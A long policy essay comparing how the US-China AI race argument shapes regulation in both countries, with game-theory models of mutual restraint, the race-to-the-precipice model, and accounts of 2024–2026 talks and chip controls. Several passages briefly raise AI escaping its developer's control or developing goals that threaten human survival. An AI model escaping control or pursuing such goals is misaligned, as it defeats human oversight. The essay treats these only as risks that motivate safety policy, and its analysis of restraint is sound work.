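The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It directs the government to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state regulation and buy more AI. Fortune (2025) traced its emphasis on speed to Silicon Valley's "accelerationists", who hold that if superintelligence is inevitable, the United States should reach it before China does. In its earlier comments to the government on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

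The overlap between the plan and what OpenAI wanted suggests influence, but the administration hardly needed persuading. Several of Trump's advisers were investors who already opposed regulation, and the administration had set its direction six months earlier by revoking Biden's order. The race argument was probably more a justification for the plan than a cause of it. It may have mattered more for the parts on data centres and military procurement, which cost money and needed a public purpose.

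The states are a better test, because many of their legislators did want rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of the most powerful models before release. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly objecting that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He did not give China as his reason, though he may also have had the industry's competitiveness in mind.

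Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had even less success. A lobby group funded by Meta argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead", but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision against state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a milder version that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, had contested every federal move against state laws since December 2025.

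### An order postponed and guardrails refused

The best-documented case of direct influence is from May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an executive order on overseeing frontier AI. Sacks had left the White House in March, but he called Trump on 21 May to object, and Trump did not sign. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) adds that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, who both develop advanced models, made similar calls. White House staff had thought Sacks supported the order, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

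Here a decision clearly changed within hours of an argument, but it is less clear which argument changed it. Sacks regards the contest with China as potentially existential but also believes any federal regulation harms American business, and nobody has published a record of the calls. The success was also brief, because less than two weeks later Trump signed an order after all. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats the order as a major change of direction.

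In early August the leading developers agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for such reviews. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the text from the public. Oversight of frontier models was therefore growing in the summer of 2026 despite the race argument, but the United States still had no mandatory review.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day. He said that some guardrails were possible, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

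Trump repeated the point when Xi visited Washington. On 24 September he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

Five days later the White House announced another executive order and an accord with six AI companies. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of it voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"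 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

Trump's statement that the rivalry is his reason for refusing rules is stronger evidence than anything available about China, where outsiders have to infer motives from changes to the clauses of regulations. It isn't conclusive, because in Ireland he also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he doubts the dangers, he could reject rules against them even without a rival.

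Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is a more telling case because the race counted against something he said he wanted. He said AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", and then that the country must not lose its edge over China. He called the matter a top priority, but Congress was divided and had not acted. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

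### Blocking laws and adjusting rules

The race argument affects regulation differently in the two political systems. An American bill has to pass both chambers and get past the president, so its opponents need to win only once, and a bill that runs out of time has to be reintroduced. A general fear of falling behind is enough to make a few legislators hesitate, even if opponents don't show that a particular clause would end the country's lead.

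In China, the party has made AI leadership a state goal, and agencies can issue binding rules without a vote. People who want milder rules therefore argue about particular duties, such as guaranteeing that training data are true, and rarely need to mention the United States. Regulators can also take back concessions more easily, since the CAC can write another regulation within months, as it did for AI companions.

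| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the argument** | Companies, lobby groups and, since 2025, the White House | Leaders set the goal; scholars, companies and some ministries argue for development |
| **When it has most effect** | Before a law passes | Between the draft and the final text, and in enforcement |
| **What has given way** | Biden's AI order; perhaps federal bills on platforms and privacy | Duties that developers could not meet, or that would have cut off training data |
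| **What has held** | State AI laws so far, private lawsuits, chip controls on China | Bans on political content, tests before release, labels, protection of minors |
| **Which companies benefit** | Any large technology company that can present itself as a national asset | Those in industries that the leadership considers important |

The contrast between the two countries has exceptions. Trump cancelled an existing rule when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and China's comprehensive AI law has stalled much as an American bill might.

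The most important difference may be who benefits. In 2018 Facebook could invoke its value as a national asset against antitrust law, but Alibaba could not do so in 2021 because China's leadership decides which industries matter for national strength. The race argument therefore protects a wider range of companies in the United States, but less reliably, since state legislators, judges and private plaintiffs can all ignore it, while few Chinese officials would ignore a priority set by Xi.

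The United States and China have become more alike in that both governments ask less of their developers for the sake of the race while adding controls aimed at the other country. Washington restricts foreign access to chips and to its best models, and Beijing has proposed licences for exporting its own.

### Is the race real, and who gains from it?

Serious evidence suggests the race is real. AI already matters for cyber operations and weapons, and Chinese officials were reportedly alarmed in the summer of 2026 by what an American model might do to their software. R1 also showed that a Chinese developer could come close to American developers with far less computing power.

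Some rules would take up developers' time or resources. If Washington made its 30-day review compulsory and a Chinese competitor was six months behind, each review would use up a sixth of the American developer's lead in released products. It would use up less of the lead in research, because the developer could work on its next model while it waited. A duty to license every text used in training could be a greater burden, and it would fall on American companies alone because Chinese developers have little to fear from the courts over training data.

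Many of the rules that opponents have fought by citing the race with China would do little to slow American developers. A duty to report test results takes some staff time and leaves the model unchanged. Chinese developers also narrowed the gap despite facing heavier requirements before release. How much a rule would reduce the American lead has to be estimated case by case, and the people who invoke the race seldom offer an estimate.

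Those who warn about losing to China often have something to gain. Palantir and Scale AI, which both gave such warnings to Congress or the public, sold AI to the Pentagon. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington could get it done.

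The dispute over chips shows that accepting the premise of a race does little to settle which policy to adopt. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says that it wins by denying them chips. Each company's conclusion suits its business. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

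Companies can still be right about the race even if the argument benefits them, and self-interest no longer explains who uses it. The companies spent years making the argument in Washington, and by 2026 officials were making it without them. In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown, while the president cited the race as a reason not to slow down. Trump's allies dismissed the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, as critics used to dismiss the executives' talk of China.

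### Frontier models or wide use?

The American argument assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. Most specialists in Chinese policy doubt that China's leaders see it this way. Their plans concentrate on getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but commits the government to no particular approach. The NDRC, writing in the party newspaper, compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that brought benefits through wide use rather than through one decisive invention.

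Instructions to local officials are better evidence than such comparisons because they direct money. In a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that warns about the effects of technology, Matt Sheehan pointed out that the government was telling these officials to subsidise applications. China was short of advanced chips, so a government secretly gathering them for one giant project would be unlikely to encourage every province to use them for health care and manufacturing. Sheehan granted that nobody outside could rule out a hidden data centre, and that much depends on how many chips such a project would need. The argument is also weaker if hospitals and factories can use chips that are unsuitable for training frontier models.

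Some Chinese developers want to build artificial general intelligence, as OpenAI does. Sheehan described DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a believer in it who seems to think, like Altman, that reaching it will depend a lot on computing power. Selina Xu, the other guest, thought that companies like DeepSeek were the exception and that most of the industry was trying to profit from applications. Chinese developers also spend far less than American ones, but this may not reflect their goals, since a company that can't buy the chips will spend less on them whatever it wants to build.

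The constraint on chips is loosening. Before the American controls of 2022, Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of China's market for AI chips, and within three years they had nearly half, according to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. Chen, a researcher at Harvard, thinks the controls slowed China's leading laboratories but also gave Chinese companies an acute "sense of urgency" about replacing American technology. If limited access to chips kept China's ambitions modest, those ambitions may grow.

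Chen also rejects the choice between building better frontier models and spreading their use. Better models make wide use easier, for example by giving factory robots a grasp of distance and movement that models trained on text lack. But a country can have the best model and still fail to spread it through its economy, which takes suppliers, investors and manufacturers willing to install it. On this view, the United States and China are in several contests at once, of which language models are only one.

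In October 2026, Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the world's most capable models, which showed that they regard such models as valuable to the state. That is still far from a national project to build superintelligence first. The leaders' main aim is probably still wide use of AI, but they value frontier capability as a means to it more than they did in 2023. American statements could push them further in that direction. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai that Samm Sacks attended, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the Action Plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails.

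If the race depends on how widely each country uses AI, the rules most likely to make a country fall behind are those on how banks, clinics and manufacturers may use it. Safety tests for a handful of frontier models would matter much less. Some people in Washington believe instead that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting advantage. They have good reason to hurry if China is also hurrying to build it; otherwise, the United States has more time for testing than they think.

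## What does the comparison imply for mutual restraint?

The platform crackdown suggests that China's leaders could make AI developers slow down, but the softer AI rules of 2023 suggest that they would be reluctant to while they think China is behind. Mutual restraint also depends on the United States, whose president wants to keep the American lead. In autumn 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments limits how capable an AI model may become.

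### "If we slow down, China will not"

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) sets out the usual argument that the United States can't slow its AI development. The country must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, the argument goes, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson, a journalist, has often heard people in the AI industry defend American strategy on these grounds after admitting that they are not experts on China.

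If the first step is right, carrying on at full speed risks a disaster, and the fourth step does not reduce that risk. The United States would then have to find a way to slow down without China or persuade China to do the same.

How far the second step holds depends on the size of the slowdown. The United States could require some safety tests at little cost to its lead, whereas pausing for a year would cost a great deal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". "Pacing" here means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Amodei wrote that America's ability to do this would depend on how far its companies were ahead of China's, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

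The third step usually leaves out whether the United States would slow down too. China might refuse to slow down alone or at an American company's demand, but agree if the United States also slowed down and let China verify it. Evidence of refusal in the first two cases is weak evidence that China would refuse a mutual, verified slowdown.

Chinese officials can also make the same argument about the United States. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* in the state newspaper Global Times. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that America won't slow down, so China can't. If each government expects the other to continue and therefore continues itself, both predictions come true, even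 if each would have preferred that both slow down.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country. The other country's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

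Mutual restraint is the best outcome here because both countries avoid the danger. A country that races alone gains the lead but faces more of the danger, and slowing down alone is the worst outcome.

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. A country that slows down can expect 4p, and a country that races can expect 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. At even odds, slowing down is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. At 80 percent, slowing down is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which both players want to cooperate, but only if each is confident enough that the other will.

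If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing down at every probability. Even a country that is certain its rival will slow down gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down too. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't produce mutual restraint when it is played only once.

Much of the disagreement in Washington is about whether that number is 3 or 5. People who fear losing control of AI think that winning the race alone would still be dangerous, so they choose a low number. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a high one. For someone who believes that, racing is the better choice whatever China does, so better evidence about China's intentions would make no difference.

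Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose they choose once a year and each responds to cheating by racing from then on. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later year, by getting 2 instead of 4. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating for any country that values each year at least a third as much as the year before. But this works only if the other side notices cheating quickly and a year's head start doesn't decide the contest permanently.

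The two countries may also value the outcomes differently. Suppose American chip controls hold China back, so that slowing down alone would harm the United States less, and the value of that outcome to the United States rises from 0 to 1. In the first version of the example, the United States would then need only a 50 percent chance that China reciprocates. This is roughly the argument for combining chip controls with a slowdown.

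The same controls could have the opposite effect on China. If mutual restraint would leave China permanently in second place, it might value that outcome at 3 instead of 4. Slowing down would then be worth 3p, which is less than 2 + p unless p is 1. A policy that makes a slowdown safer for the country ahead can therefore remove the other country's reason to take part.

### What the race model adds

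The example allows only two levels of safety and leaves out how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both degrees of safety and the closeness of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

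A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's working AI is as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

If two teams know each other's ability and the stronger one leads by 0.3, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's level, s. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − 0.3. If it doesn't try to overtake, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The leader's safety level therefore can't exceed its lead divided by the weaker team's enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because above that level the weaker team would do better by cutting its own safety to overtake.

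When enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

This gives some support to both sides of the argument over chip controls. A larger American lead would allow American developers to be more careful. But the gain shrinks if the controls also make each country more hostile to the other's success, and doubling both the lead and the hostility would leave the danger unchanged. DeepSeek's R1 model narrowed the gap in January 2025, which would have left the leader in such a race less room for caution.

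Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore leave some of the danger in place if several companies in each country kept competing.

Their most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' abilities can raise the risk of disaster. Take two teams with enmity of 1, each equally likely to have any ability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both know both abilities, the chance averages two thirds, because teams that discover they are nearly level have to give up almost all their safety to stay ahead.

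That doesn't make verification harmful, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, inspect each other or punish cheating. They learn how able a rival is, not whether it has kept a promise. In practice, an inspector who visits a data centre might learn both, so negotiators would want checks that reveal whether a country is obeying a limit and as little as possible about how good its models are.

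### What the crackdown and the AI rules suggest

The crackdown suggests that China could keep its side of an agreement to slow AI development. Regulators needed only days to stop Ant's listing and pull Didi's app from stores, and the leadership accepted the losses to investors. Few Chinese companies train frontier models, and those that offer chatbots to the public need the state's approval to release them. If Xi agreed to a slowdown, Chinese developers would probably have to obey within days, whereas an American president might need Congress to act and could face lawsuits.

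Leaders who can impose a limit this quickly can also remove it quickly, as China's leaders did when they eased the crackdown in 2022. American negotiators would have reason to worry that Beijing might drop an agreement as quickly. Chinese negotiators would have a similar worry about Washington, where Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

The AI rules are more informative about China's willingness to accept limits. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made China look behind, the CAC dropped duties that would have burdened developers. A government that wouldn't insist on accurate training data when it looked behind seems unlikely to accept a cap on training itself. China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons. In 2020 it declined to join American and Russian arms control talks, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller.

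This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the slump and the memory of the crackdown also pushed the CAC towards milder rules in 2023. Chinese leaders might accept burdensome limits even when behind the United States, if they thought the danger was great enough. The chatbot dispute did not test this, because it concerned false answers, personal data and forbidden speech.

If technological confidence makes leaders more willing to regulate, as Singer and Sheehan argue, China should become more open to limits as it catches up. But the United States has more to fear from slowing down when its lead is small, so China might be most willing to accept a limit when Washington is least willing to offer one.

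The design of the limit could ease this problem. Freezing both countries at their current capabilities would lock in the American lead. A common ceiling on capability would constrain American developers first and let Chinese developers catch up. China should therefore prefer a ceiling, and the United States should prefer a freeze.

Both readings face a deeper difficulty because none of the Chinese limits, from the crackdown to the outward controls, restricted how capable an AI model could become. A government could enforce all of them strictly and still want the most powerful models it can get.

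A limit on frontier AI would have to cover the army and state laboratories as well as private companies. The crackdown shows how the party treats private companies that displease it, but not whether it would restrict its own programmes. China's leaders also chose each earlier limit for their own purposes, but mutual restraint would require them to keep one partly because a foreign government had asked for it.

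### How China received the idea of a slowdown

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage of this in mainstream Chinese media but no official statements or major policy debate.

Amodei's essay of 12 September drew a much stronger reaction. Besides a slowdown, he called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He described the Chinese Communist Party as the main authoritarian rival. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

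Editorials in Global Times and China Daily then objected to what they saw as a two-stage plan, in which the United States would first hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use its lead to set up a global safety regime that excluded China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify their enormous spending and to obtain rules that would keep out smaller American competitors. The Chinese experts Qi quoted went further, saying that both Amodei and the Americans who opposed a slowdown wanted to contain China.

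Sheehan and Zhuang point out that these attacks hardly addressed pacing itself. They say that when a proposal comes with an attack on the party, officials will answer the attack. The reaction is therefore good evidence that China would reject a slowdown tied to chip controls, but poor evidence of how it would respond to one offered on equal terms.

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside official circles. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Americans raised much the same doubts. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. But Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community is in no way embracing the idea.

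Outsiders can't check these conversations, and people who talk to foreign researchers may be more favourable to cooperation than the officials who would decide. Even so, given these conversations, the flat statement that "China won't slow down" is too confident. The interest in cooperation that these people express is a reason to set p above zero in the worked example, but hardly a reason to set it as high as 2/3.

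On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

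Chinese developers are talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The post reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called such improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond that level. If so, they would see less reason to slow down than Amodei does, even if they trusted the Americans.

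### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI resulted from a meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. It did not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack or propose targets, and it provided no way to check compliance.

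This was still a real, if narrow, commitment to limit the use of AI. It was easy to make because neither country would gain much from being first to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and both would be in danger if either did. In the worked example, this corresponds to a very low value for racing alone, which gives each government its own reason to comply even if it distrusts the other.

The two governments returned to the subject of AI under Trump. After he visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University describes the first round as an exchange between diplomats and science officials. Citing Reuters, it says that the two countries' trade negotiators now do most of the coordination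 on AI. These negotiators meet often and have a stable channel, so Fudan's analysts expected the talks to lean towards practical matters such as export controls.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the dialogue and the incident channel. During the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His claim about China is hard to reconcile with Xi's call for human control.

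ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports, but the Chinese text uses the term AI throughout. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

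The published wording omits most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

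Unless governments agree on which incidents they must report, a government can keep quiet about an embarrassing one and say that it was too minor. It also has a reason to do so, because a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control reveals something about the model's capabilities.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the meeting differently. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne). The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Bessent also did not define involvement, which in a literal sense includes an officer approving a long list of targets chosen by AI, with a few seconds for each.

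The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The only agreement both accounts could support is a general one on keeping people in control. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since such summaries are selective, but it means China has not publicly committed to the words he used.

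Trump's position also shifted within a day. On the day of the meeting he rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. The two statements are compatible if Trump wants a deal with China alone, but he did not say what the guardrails would be. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

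| Meeting | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning and targeting systems; verification |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Date, subjects and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by or in November; an incident channel | Triggers, content of warnings, staffing, what follows an alert |
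| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions and "joint guardrails" | Which decisions count, what involvement means, what the guardrails are, verification |

None of these agreements includes inspections or any other way to check compliance. This gap matters little for the incident channel, which only carries information. It matters more for the military commitment, because nobody outside an army can see whether a person or a program made a decision. It would matter most for a limit on frontier development, because each country would lose heavily if the other cheated in secret.

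Negotiators would at least have some shared terms for such a limit. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same figure. Someone would still have to measure how much computing each country's developers used. China's safety institutions, which have little formal power over the leading companies, cannot yet do that.

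The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed an easier start, in which the two governments would use their September talks to define the most urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore a slowdown. The published results of the summit don't mention a slowdown, though the governments could still discuss one in their dialogue.

### The November chip rule

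On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on advanced chips took effect. Earlier controls covered chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. The new rule closes this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

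The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exclusion. Other provisions make it harder for chip factories to treat a customer's advanced chips as exempt from the controls.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the chip controls in the same week that he presented the military understanding as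 a major achievement.

Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right that an agreement limited to military decisions is compatible with competition, because rivals can agree to keep a person in charge of launching weapons while each tries to build better ones.

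For frontier AI, the two policies are harder to separate. The chip rule is meant to slow Chinese developers without China's consent and without slowing American developers. To Beijing, it looks much like the first stage of the plan that Chinese editorials attributed to Amodei. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to slow their developers whatever they do, they gain nothing by restraining those developers voluntarily.

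Washington could instead offer to relax the rule in return for a limit it could verify. Such an exchange would be easy to arrange because trade negotiators already coordinate the AI talks. But the United States has made no such offer, and one may appeal less to China each year. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was building its own supply.

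A move to Chinese chips would also make verification harder. A foreign data centre that needs an American licence has to report to the US government on its Chinese customers, at least when it supplies them with significant computing power. If those customers instead train their models in China on Huawei's chips, American officials will know less about how much computing power they use, and an agreement to limit that computing power would depend more on inspections that neither government has yet proposed.
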